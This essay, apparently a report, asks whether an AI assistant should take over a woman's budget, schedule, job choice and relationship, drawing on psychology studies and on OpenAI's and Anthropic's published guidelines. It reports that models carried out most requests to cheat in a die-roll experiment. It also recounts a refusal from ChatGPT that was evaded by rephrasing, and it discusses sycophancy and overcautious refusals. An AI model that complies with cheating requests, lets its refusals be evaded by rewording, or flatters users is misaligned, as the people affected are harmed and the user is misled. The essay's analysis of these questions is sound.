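Maya and Owen met long ago, so research on existing couples is more relevant to her question. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 datasets on 11,196 couples, followed for 14 months on average. People's own judgements about the relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed and how much they appreciated them, explained up to 45% of the variation in how they rated its quality at the time, and up to 18% at the end of each study. Once the model included those judgements, adding either person's personality or the partner's answers did not improve its predictions. None of the measures predicted whose relationship would get better or worse.

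The 45% now looks less impressive. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) found, in two surveys with 3,439 people, that a single overall feeling about the relationship accounted for 73% and 82% of what answers to questions meant to measure different things had in common. People who are happy with a partner tend to describe that partner as respectful, affectionate and committed too. The 2020 model may therefore have partly predicted people's satisfaction from answers that already reflected it.

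If Maya answered a long questionnaire about Owen the morning after a quarrel, she would probably mark him down on everything, and all thirty answers would reflect the same bad mood. The assistant could learn roughly how she feels about him now, but so could she, by asking herself on several different days. She most needs to know whether they will be happier in two years, and these studies give no sign that anyone can predict that from what couples report about themselves. An assistant with years of her messages might do better because it has different information, but someone would have to test that before she relied on it.

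### What AI matchmakers decide

The matchmakers that companies launched or announced in 2025 and 2026 mostly replace browsing. Bumble's tool, Dates, interviews users privately about their values, goals and way of life. When it finds two people who seem compatible, it notifies both and explains the match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout* (2026). Users control which topics a possible match sees, and the tool does not write their messages. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, says she would not have picked her own husband from his profile but that an AI agent could have brought them together. Her claim about the profile is believable, because stated preferences predict attraction poorly, but the research gives less support to her claim about the agent.

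Other services differ mainly in how they collect information. Known interviews people aloud for half an hour (Song, *AI Dating App*, 2026). At one of its events, guests opened envelopes to learn whom the software had paired them with (South China Morning Post, *No more swiping?*, 2026). Romeo & Juliet uses one AI to interview a client for five minutes and another to search for a match who meets the client's non-negotiable requirements. Another app, Wavelength, had suggested more than thirty people to a woman in Bengaluru, who was free to reject each one, as a daughter with tolerant parents would be. She said she had not found her person yet (Hindustan Times, *Cheat code*).

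Flutrr goes further by letting a client's AI avatar chat with the avatars of possible partners. This spares people the work of rejecting and being rejected, but software can then turn someone down before either human has heard of the other. A user who is introduced to a bad match wastes an evening but learns that the match was bad, whereas she never learns about a good partner whom the avatars ruled out. The speed-dating results suggest that software has little basis for ruling people out beyond obvious deal-breakers such as wanting children.

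DUO (2026), a matchmaker that works by text message, has ambitions closer to Maya's. Its press release presents relationships as the first step towards AI that helps with careers, education, money and other important decisions. For now, DUO proposes introductions and gives its reasons. The press release includes no test of whether its matches do better than chance. All these services leave the two people to decide whether they like each other.

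### Why choosing is part of the commitment

Maya already knows Owen, so she doesn't need the introduction that parents and dating apps are good at providing. She has to decide whether to commit to him, and a commitment is partly made by choosing it. Business Insider's *There's a lesson anyone can learn from couples* cites a description of mornings when the children are screaming and nobody feels in love, and a person stays because they have agreed to love their partner. Only someone who has made that agreement can stay for that reason. A person who stays with a partner only while staying scores highest has not made a commitment, though Maya can have a good reason to take a job without ever having promised herself to it.

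Many couples in arranged marriages become devoted to a spouse whom others picked, but they make the commitment themselves, even if they make it to please their parents. The parents also choose once, whereas Maya's assistant keeps its authority, so an order to stay with Owen lasts only until the next order. In January it might tell her to stay, and in March to leave because she got a pay rise or wrote to it after an argument. To commit to Owen, she would have to take back the decision about whether to stay with him.

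Many couples drift into living together and are happy, so a defender could reply that love doesn't need a decision, and that Maya could drift too while the assistant ran her budget. That is fair about how couples begin, but she could no longer drift once she had asked the assistant to decide whether she should leave.

### Owen's consent

A relationship also needs the other person's agreement. Even Moravians who drew a "yes" from the marriage lot could turn the match down. An employer also has to agree to hire Maya, but the hospital in the other city will hardly care whether she accepted after long thought or because a program told her to. Owen has good reason to care how she decided, because part of what he wants is for her to want him.

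Maya can follow the assistant's order to stay only if Owen also wants to stay, and an assistant that has only her account and tends to agree with users about their relationships is badly placed to judge whether he does. She can follow an order to leave on her own, and Owen has no right to prevent it, however she reached the decision. Leaving is also harder to undo than staying.

If Maya stays because the AI assistant told her to and doesn't tell Owen, he may turn down jobs or have a child with her believing that she chose him. Spouses in an arranged marriage usually know how the match came about, but Owen would be agreeing under a mistaken belief that Maya could have corrected.

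If Owen also had an assistant and obeyed it as she obeys hers, both assistants could tell their users to stay. The couple would then stay together without either knowing whether the other wanted to. They could find out only by talking to each other, preferably without their assistants drafting what they say.

Maya therefore owes Owen an explanation before the assistant decides about him, not just a report of the decision afterward. He might accept her terms, as people accept partners who defer to a parent or a priest, or he might leave before the assistant answers.

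## Why people pick or avoid a machine as the decider

Owen might accept Maya deferring to a parent or a priest but still object to her deferring to a computer program. Many people share that reluctance, though it depends heavily on what the program is deciding. Psychologists have found evidence both that people avoid machines and that they prefer them.

### From aversion to appreciation

Since the 1950s, researchers have shown that simple statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts do, yet people often ignore the formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced this partly to people seeing the formulas make mistakes. In one study, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had first seen 15 of the model's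 forecasts next to the true results chose the model less often than those who had not, although the model was more accurate than the participants.

Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better than the human. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not discourage people from choosing the human in the same way.

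Maya will see her assistant's mistakes in some areas and not in others. If it forgets to pay the gas bill, she will get a reminder and may stop letting it handle bills. But if it wrongly tells her to leave Owen, she will never see the life she would have had with him. She could therefore lose faith in the assistant where it is fairly reliable and keep trusting it where nobody knows whether it is reliable.

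Later writers often cited the study as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. But participants who had not seen the model perform mostly chose it, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out. Their own experiments gave everyone identical advice and changed only its label. In one, 286 people read about a man or woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and guessed how attractive, funny and enjoyable the first person would find the second. They then received advice and could revise their guesses. The researchers measured the weight people put on it:

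weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 48 has given the advice a weight of 40%. On average, people gave advice a weight of 38% when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 26% when it was labeled as coming from 48 people. The difference between these averages is 0.44 times the typical spread among individuals (*d* = 0.44). A random person from the "algorithm" group would have relied more on the advice than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this result, and the researchers on average expected the opposite.

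People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The matchmaking task was also about strangers, and Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats a suggestion that people may welcome algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves.

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) also found, in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increased that trust. In their research, more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it described choosing a date as something that relies on quantifiable data. This is slightly worrying for Maya, because an advertisement can make dating seem measurable without making the software any better at it.

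People are more reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked about choices in driving, law, medicine and war, and found that people objected to machines making them even when the results were good. They seemed to object partly because they believed machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advising a human reduced the aversion, but the researchers found it hard to eliminate.

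### What predicts the preference

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 160 studies covering over 80,000 people. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan.

People favoured AI only when it seemed more capable than humans *and* the task did not seem to need personal treatment, as in predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. The average effect in those cases was *d* = 0.27 in AI's favour. When either condition failed, it was *d* = −0.50, a preference for humans nearly twice as strong. With effects of these sizes, individuals can still differ considerably from the average.

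Maya's budget probably meets both conditions, at least in her view. Her question about Owen fails the second, because few questions call for more personal treatment, and most people would doubt that it meets the first. She is asking to be told what to do, which the average participant would rather hear from a human, if from anyone.

The second condition may be harder to apply to newer assistants. Many of the pooled studies described the AI in a sentence or two, while an assistant with a long memory can mention Owen's father and the overdraft in the same reply. Maya may feel it is treating her as an individual even if its picture of her relationship is one-sided.

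Two studies from 2025 suggest that people can like a piece of moral advice from a machine without wanting a machine as their adviser, let alone as the one who decides. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian* (Myers and Everett) found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser.

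### Why use can grow while people say they are averse

Experiments on aversion to machines usually compare a machine with a human who is available to help. Someone who can't sleep at one in the morning may have to choose between a chatbot and nobody, and some Claude users said they could not reach or afford a professional. People who would prefer a counsellor can therefore still use a chatbot every night.

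Averages also obscure how much people differ. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference. The number of conversations people have with machines about personal matters can grow rapidly even if half the public never has one.

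People are also more willing to use a machine when they have some control over its answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the researchers who named algorithm aversion, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users have much more control than that, since they can argue, add a detail or ask again. Maya has promised herself not to do any of these, so she won't have that comfort unless she breaks her promise.

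People may also not notice that they are letting a machine decide. The donors who shared their chat histories underestimated how much they used AI as an oracle. Someone who objects to "machines making moral decisions" in a survey may not count the question she asked an AI last night about her sister.

### Shifting blame to a person or a die

Some people delegate because they expect others to blame them less for the result. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students who had 20 points to divide. The first player could split the points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. In some versions he could instead leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up 1 point to take up to 7 points away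 from the other players.

In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. The table gives the average number of points people took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator, who could have delegated to a person | 4.27 | 0.75 |
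| The person he delegated to | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator, who could have delegated to a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die he delegated to | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the dictator's punishment by about 70%, and delegating to the die cut it by about 36%. Dictators seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated to the second player when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a further group that played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and punishers did not become harsher toward dictators who delegated.

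Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring each player's responsibility as that player's share of the increase in the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose everyone expects the dictator and the second player each to choose unfairly a third of the time. Delegating leaves the probability at a third. The second player's unfair choice then raises it to certainty, so nearly all the responsibility is his. This measure predicted punishment better than the inequality of the outcome or the unkindness of the players' intentions did.

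The measure describes how people punish and would be a poor guide to how they should. It assigns almost no responsibility even to a dictator who delegates because he wants the unfair split and expects his partner to choose it. The players were also strangers, and the stakes were a few Swiss francs.

An AI assistant falls between the second player and the die. Like the second player, it gives what looks like a judgement, with reasons, but it has no more to lose as punishment than the die does.

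### Cheating through a machine

Delegating can also make it easier for people to get something they would not openly ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a common test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

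In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program do it. People with a program instructed it in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were almost the same.

| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
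| Reported every roll personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A person who cheats by writing rules has to state something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, she only has to ask for more profit, and the program produces the false reports. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to spell out what they are doing.

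The 15% honesty rate probably overstates how many people meant to lie. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. The result held when the researchers changed the labels, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. But someone who left the dial near the middle may have seen this as a compromise rather than a lie. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to explain this way, because the people writing rules had to choose each false report.

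In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the model for more of it. But the models complied far more often than the human helpers did. Three of the four models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. About half of the human helpers refused such requests, although the researchers paid them to comply. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced them and may behave differently.

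After trying both kinds of helper, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Here too, what people say they prefer may differ from what they do, since half of those with a free choice in the second study had used the program.

Other experiments limit how far one can generalise. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that advice encouraging people to lie about a die roll made them lie more, whether an AI or a human had written it and whether or not they were told which. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people who acted through artificial agents were more cooperative in a game where a group has to pool money to avert a shared loss, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse.

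Maya's question about Owen involves no money, but she could use the assistant in much the same way as the dial. She might not be able to write "tell me to leave him", because that would mean admitting she wants to. But after a week of quarrels, she could write "do whatever makes me happiest" and be fairly sure of the answer. If she would have responded to an order to stay by asking again until the answer changed, she was using the assistant as cover for a decision she had already made.

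### Do people blame someone who delegates to a machine?

Few experiments have directly tested why people pick or avoid a machine as the decider, and their results are mixed. In *Rage Against the Machine* (2018), Gogoll and Uhl let people delegate a task that affected someone else's earnings to a machine or to another person. People hesitated to use the machine, and observers were rather critical of those who did. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), however, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that people could escape punishment for a harmful result more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

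The two results may be compatible. Observers may disapprove of giving a machine a moral task, yet find it harder to hold the delegator responsible for the particular harm that follows. But the second result seems to conflict with the die experiment, in which delegating to a device protected people less than delegating to a human did. Perhaps observers blame the delegator less when the machine seems to make decisions than when it obviously doesn't. The sums were small in all three experiments, and a single change in the rules could explain the difference.

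The blame that a delegator escapes does not necessarily fall on the machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies comparing the two kinds of interaction and found that people attribute less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans. Some of the blame may disappear, which would suit the delegator but not the person harmed.

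### Guilt, blame and responsibility

When Maya delegates a decision, she may feel less guilty, other people may blame her less, and she may actually be less responsible, meaning she has less to answer for. Each can happen without the others. A careful driver who hits a child may feel guilty for life despite having done nothing wrong, and a swindler whom nobody suspects is responsible for his fraud even if he feels no guilt.

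The experiments are mainly about blame. Punishment points measure how angry the other players were, not whether the dictator deserved to lose them. Köbis and colleagues asked participants in the die-roll study about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the study doesn't show that delegating reduced guilt. Steffel and Williams's participants still felt partly responsible for choices they imagined handing over, so any relief may be incomplete.

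A machine is poorly suited to take over responsibility. Ruth's investment manager has reason to take her complaints seriously, because he can lose money or his licence. An assistant can explain and apologise in seconds, but it loses nothing by doing so. If Owen reproached it, it would reply sympathetically, and it would be just as sympathetic to Maya the next morning.

This may leave nobody properly responsible for some harms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The argument is strongest when a machine acts by itself. It is weak if the assistant tells Maya to leave and she packs her own boxes, because she knows what she is doing and could stop. If the assistant sends Owen a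 cruel message that she never saw, she has a better excuse because she didn't choose the wording, though she did choose to let a program write to him unchecked.

Unlike the program, the company that built the assistant can be held responsible. If it trained the assistant to agree with users, it may share responsibility for an order that merely repeated Maya's complaint. But this doesn't have to reduce Maya's responsibility. Someone who hires an arsonist is no less responsible because the arsonist is also responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure divides up a fixed total of responsibility, which is convenient for predicting punishment, but moral responsibility isn't limited in that way.

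Delegation can still excuse some mistakes. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a competent doctor prescribed it has done nothing wrong, since she had good reason to rely on him. Maya could claim the same excuse if her assistant had handled her bills correctly for a year and then missed one. But the excuse depends on evidence that the delegate is reliable, and Maya has no evidence that her assistant is reliable at judging whom she should live with.

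### If the assistant tells Maya to leave Owen

Suppose the assistant tells Maya on a Sunday night to leave her partner, and she moves out on Monday. At first she may feel relieved that months of indecision are over and that she didn't have to make the choice. She could feel guilty later. People who have left a partner often console themselves with their reasons for leaving, but she may have only the assistant's reasons.

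Her friends might blame her less if they think she was exhausted and pushed by a persuasive program. They might also think worse of her for consulting it. Owen has more to complain about than a player in a points game. Besides the loss itself, he can object that she never considered what five years with him were worth, and that she gave the program only her side. Even if the order makes him less angry about the first complaint, it causes the second.

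Her responsibility is much the same however she defends herself. If she thinks the assistant's reasons are good, they are now her reasons, and she can give them to Owen without mentioning the assistant. If she doesn't, she has left him for reasons she doesn't accept, which is harder to justify than an ordinary bad decision.

"It told me to" would be a better excuse if the assistant had misled her. If it had misread a message on her phone and told her as fact that Owen was seeing someone else, she would have acted on a false belief, and how far she was to blame would depend on how easily she could have checked it. Since she could have asked Owen, she would still owe him an apology.

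## Whether an assistant should accept

Maya could not blame the assistant for an order it had declined to give. In May 2023, the journalist Maxwell Strachan asked ChatGPT to run his life. It declined, but he got round the refusal by rephrasing his request.

### A refusal that lasted one message

In VICE's *I Asked ChatGPT To Control My Life, and It Immediately Fell Apart*, Strachan reports that ChatGPT first told him it could not make decisions for him and that keeping his autonomy mattered for his personal growth. He then asked for a daily schedule for a technology journalist who wanted to be healthy and productive. ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and wrote one.

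By the next morning he was asking ChatGPT whether he should take out the rubbish and whether he could have breakfast, which the schedule had left out. It said yes to both. He got very little work done, and much of the burden fell on his wife. When she asked him to fetch paint, he sent her a reply that ChatGPT had suggested, and she offered to go herself. He gave up that night, after she and the dog came home from a walk covered in ticks and the new schedule gave him 13 minutes with her before he had to start work again.

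ChatGPT had refused to "control my life" but still wrote Strachan a schedule. Writing a timetable makes sense for most people who ask, because they will treat it as a suggestion, but Strachan had just explained that he wanted something to obey. A refusal that depends on wording mainly stops people who say openly what they want. It also left Strachan without protections that an open agreement might have included, such as a limit on what the schedule could cover or a date for reviewing it. The only person in a position to protect him was his editor, who instead made him carry on for an extra day.

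He got a decision just as easily when ChatGPT offered only advice. When he asked for the third time whether to work or to play with his dog, ChatGPT listed five things to consider. He took the list as a hint to work and asked if he had understood correctly, and ChatGPT said he should work.

This was one journalist's comic account of using a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, so it is poor evidence of how assistants behave now. Even the initial refusal may have become less typical, since ChatGPT offered to run McKay's day for her in 2026.

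### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) covers questions like Maya's about Owen. It promises "guiding—not deciding" when people face personal challenges. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask her questions and go through the pros and cons, but not give her an answer. OpenAI said new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon.

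The answer is less clear if Maya insists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Users can override OpenAI's lower-ranking defaults but not its higher-ranking rules. The statement about boyfriends doesn't specify which kind it is. If it is only a default, Maya can override it by writing that she wants orders rather than options.

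In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also aims to maximise users' "autonomy", which seems to mean their freedom to use and customise the tool as they like. ChatGPT would serve Maya's autonomy in that sense by obeying her. OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy, but it lists this with manipulation and exclusion. That suggests it had in mind people who use AI against others, whereas Maya is handing over her own decisions.

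OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what a model can do, but not adults' personal decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states the general aim that models should help users make "their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its assistant, relies more on judgement than on rules. Two of its aims conflict in Maya's case because she is choosing to become reliant on Claude. The first is that Claude should respect people's right to make choices about their own lives, including risky ones, though it may voice concern. The second is that Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself.

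Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Maya may well feel the same about comparing electricity tariffs, but it is harder to say what she would endorse about Owen, because she was too tired to reflect on much when she wrote her message. An assistant could find out more by asking her again once she has slept well.

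Anthropic also worries about too much caution. It doesn't want Claude to lecture people, give vague answers, or do a watered-down version of a task without admitting it. But in its study of guidance conversations, it warns against overconfident verdicts based on one person's account, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. Under these rules, Claude could give Maya a frank opinion about the job if it was open about what it didn't know, but it could hardly order her to leave Owen.

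Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, and there is little public evidence of how well the models support users' autonomy. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor this in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, but its study gives no results. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the *Model Spec*. Such tests could show whether ChatGPT withholds a verdict on a user's boyfriend, but not whether the user then makes up her own mind or asks another chatbot.

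### Refusing or obeying

An assistant could refuse to decide anything for Maya, do as she asks, give her only advice, or accept with conditions.

The best argument for refusing is that Maya can't hand over her life unless someone accepts it, and whoever accepts helps her to stop running it. Mill thought a court should not return a runaway slave to his master, even if the man had sold himself voluntarily. A company could likewise decline to have its assistant give Maya orders without claiming any right to stop her living as she likes. The comparison is imperfect, because the slave wants to leave and Maya wants to carry on, but it shows that one can respect a person's freedom without helping her to give it up.

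But refusing everything would leave her overdrawn and short of sleep, and it would treat her electricity bill as seriously as her relationship. It probably wouldn't work either, because after reading about Strachan she would know to ask for a budget and a timetable without mentioning that she meant to obey them. A blanket rule could also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic fears that if it trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics came up, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it was talking to.

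Obeying takes Maya at her word. She is an adult who explained what she wanted and why, her request is legal, and she can withdraw it at any time. If the assistant answers with warnings and questions, it treats her as if she couldn't have meant what she wrote. People also hand over many decisions to personal trainers and accountants without being asked to justify it.

But respecting Maya's request doesn't give the assistant the knowledge to carry it out, since it has heard only her side. A heart surgeon who declines to operate on someone's knee isn't being disrespectful. The argument from respect also covers only Maya's own affairs, and Owen's home and plans are not hers to hand over. Strachan's wife apparently agreed to let him try his experiment, but she still ended up doing his errands.

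### One answer for a thousand people

A friend who tells Maya to leave Owen affects one couple, but an assistant's habits affect everyone who asks it a similar question. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. A thousand people sending Maya's message would probably include some who were severely depressed, some who were afraid of their partner, and some who had thought about the arrangement for a year and knew exactly what they wanted.

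If an assistant agreed to decide for everyone who asked, even a small bias would affect many people. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 out of every 1,000 people who ask whether to leave their partners should leave, but the assistant's training makes it tell 550 to do so. It would wrongly tell at least 50 people to end a relationship they should have kept. Cheng and colleagues cite estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI each month, and they worry that the companies behind a few systems could gain disproportionate influence over people's values.

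Nobody knows how many people hand over serious decisions to an AI assistant. TechRadar's *Don't ask ChatGPT 'What should I do?'* reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 46% had let AI make a difficult decision for them. The survey came from Headway, an app that sells short lessons, so it deserves little weight. But even a tenth of that share would be a very large number of people.

This is a strong objection to obeying on matters such as Owen, but it doesn't show that assistants should refuse. If an assistant refuses a thousand people, most will probably stay where they are, and Levitt's coin tosses suggest that some would have been happier with a change. Advice influences people too. The worry about scale mainly counts against answers that come from the model's habits instead of the user's circumstances. It applies much less to a thousand budgets, each based on the user's own bank statements,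 than to a thousand verdicts on partners the assistant has never met.

### Giving advice or accepting on terms

Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant would turn Maya's question about Owen into a request for advice. This leaves the decision with her and may improve it by changing the question. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* compares the advice its author hoped AI would give in various important situations with the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave. The author often wanted the AI to point out how important the decision was and to ask whether the person was approaching it in the right way, or might need to involve other people or consider more options. Maya presents the job and Owen as alternatives, and a good adviser would ask whether she had looked for a better-paid job nearby.

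Most of the people who donated their chat histories said they wanted at least as much help with their own thinking as direction, but Maya doesn't. She asked for orders because she was tired of weighing things up, and advice would give her more to weigh. Sunstein would call giving her advice instead choice-requiring paternalism. It may not even protect her independence, because people in the UK trial readily followed a chatbot's advice, and Strachan turned advice into an instruction with just one more question. If the assistant does give advice instead of an order, it should at least tell her so, because otherwise she may think she has received the order she asked for.

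An assistant could instead accept part of the request and state its terms. It would list the decisions it was willing to make, give a short reason for each one, let Maya reject any of them without ending the arrangement, and stop on an agreed date unless she renewed it. The limits would keep it from deciding questions it knows too little about. The reasons would help her explain to Owen why she had cancelled their holiday, beyond saying that the assistant told her to. A veto would have let Strachan skip the ten minutes he spent drinking one glass of water because it was on the schedule.

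These terms give Maya much of the relief she wants, and they resemble the mandate an investor gives a manager. Their main weakness is that she could become dependent anyway. She might approve each renewal without thinking, or ask the assistant whether to renew. The company has little reason to discourage her. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about how long they stay, but it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If Maya could no longer draw up a budget herself, she would come back every day, and this measure would count her visits as a sign that the product was useful.

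A renewal date therefore needs to come with a test of whether Maya can manage without the assistant. Every six months, she could do the budget herself and have the assistant check it afterwards. She would then know, before renewing, whether she was doing so for convenience or because she couldn't budget alone, in which case she could ask for help learning how. She may dislike this, but it would take only a few hours twice a year.

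Offering such terms also carries a risk, because a well-designed button for handing over one's budget or day would attract people who would never have thought to ask. That seems acceptable for budgets, which many people would gladly stop managing, but a button for handing over relationships would be much harder to defend.

### Whether refusing is paternalistic

Some theories of autonomy imply that Maya would not be governing herself while she lived under the assistant's orders. If the company accepted one of these theories, it might conclude that it didn't have to defer to her request. People normally defer to an adult's choices about her own life because the choices are hers, and that reason wouldn't apply if Maya's choices weren't really hers.

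But such theories give the clearest reason to doubt Maya's autonomy during the months when she is obeying, and she makes the request before those months begin. An army recruiter doesn't turn away someone who has thought carefully about enlisting just because she will have to follow orders. If Maya's choice that evening was her own, a company that overrides it to protect her later autonomy is being paternalistic, because it is overriding her choice for her own good.

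It would be different if something was wrong with how Maya made the choice. She might have written the message after three nights without sleep, or because months of chatting to the assistant had convinced her that she couldn't think for herself. Her request would then be weak evidence of what she wanted, which would justify waiting and asking her again at the weekend. It would not justify refusing for good, because if she repeated the request once she was rested, there would be no more reason to wait. If the assistant had caused her self-doubt, though, a weekend might not be long enough, and she would do better to talk to someone else first.

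The assistant is badly placed to judge whether the user is autonomous. Philosophers disagree even about cases where they have stipulated all the facts, and the assistant has only what she has typed. If it could ignore her wishes whenever it judged that she was not autonomous, it would be deciding which of them counted as her own, and she never offered it that power. People who fail a philosopher's test of autonomy also keep their ordinary rights, such as choosing their own doctor, and none of the several theorists who think the willing servant is not autonomous would let a stranger make that choice for him.

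So even if Maya isn't autonomous, that is a poor reason to refuse her. Still, refusing wouldn't necessarily wrong her. Her right to run her own life may include a right to ask somebody else to run it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to agree. If she asked a friend to decide about Owen and the friend declined, the friend wouldn't have wronged her.

In 2000, the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that a court that declines to enforce a grossly unfair contract need not be acting paternalistically, because it may be unwilling to help one person exploit another. But she also thought people can be paternalistic by failing to act, if they do so because they trust their own judgement over another person's on a matter that is that person's to decide. On this view, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends largely on the reason for it.

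ChatGPT told Strachan that making his own decisions was important for his growth. That reason was paternalistic because it put his own good ahead of what he had asked for. An assistant that declines to decide about Owen because it has heard only one side is admitting that it can't do the job, not judging what is good for Maya. Concern for Owen isn't paternalistic toward Maya either, because he is a different person.

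A critic could reply that companies differ from friends. If one friend refuses, Maya can ask another. But if the few companies that make the leading assistants all refused the same request, their users would face something closer to a ban, and some of those users have nobody else to ask. This is a good reason for companies to refuse as little as they can, and for holding them to the explanations they give. An assistant that refuses because it doesn't know Owen can't give the same reason when Maya asks about her budget and it can read her bank statements.

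### Maya's four requests

The table shows roughly what each policy would mean for the four things Maya asked for.

| Request | Refuse | Obey | Advise | Accept on terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set her budget | She stays overdrawn | It controls all her spending, with no limit on its mistakes | It drafts three budgets and she picks one | It runs one account under a spending cap for six months |
| Schedule her day | She keeps her irregular hours | It fills every hour from waking to bed | It suggests a bedtime | It sets her sleep and meal times for two weeks, and she can overrule it on any day |
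| Choose her job | She decides alone | It accepts or declines the offer | It compares the posts and says which it would lean towards | It searches and applies, but she accepts or declines |
| Decide about Owen | She decides alone | It tells her to stay or leave | It asks questions and points out what she may have missed | It takes on small tasks, such as keeping an evening free for them to talk |

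The budget suits a mandate, so the assistant should accept it with conditions. The timetable needs even fewer safeguards, because a bad bedtime does little damage and she can change it the next day. The assistant could come close to simply obeying her. It should still work around her hospital shifts and leave some evenings unplanned, since Owen lives there too. It should also include meals and exercise, which ChatGPT left out for Strachan. If she keeps to the timetable for two weeks and still sleeps badly, she should see a doctor before she tries a stricter one.

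She needs advice about the job, but the advice doesn't have to be timid. The assistant can work out what she would have left each month after paying the higher rent. If she asks what it would do, it can tell her, as long as it also says what would change its mind. For example, it might lean towards turning the job down if she wants it mainly for the money, because a budget could fix part of her money problem without a move. She would still have to give the hospital her own answer.

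It should not decide about Owen on any terms. There is no small version of leaving him that she could try for two weeks, and a veto would only hand the question back to her. An assistant could reply to that part of her message like this:

> I'll take on your budget and your sleep, but I won't decide whether you stay with Owen. I've only heard your side, mostly after arguments, and it's his life as well. You don't have to settle it tonight. You could ask him this week what would have to change for him to consider moving, and wait until the next day before arguing with his answer. If you're ever afraid of him, I'd want to know, because then I'd give you very different advice.

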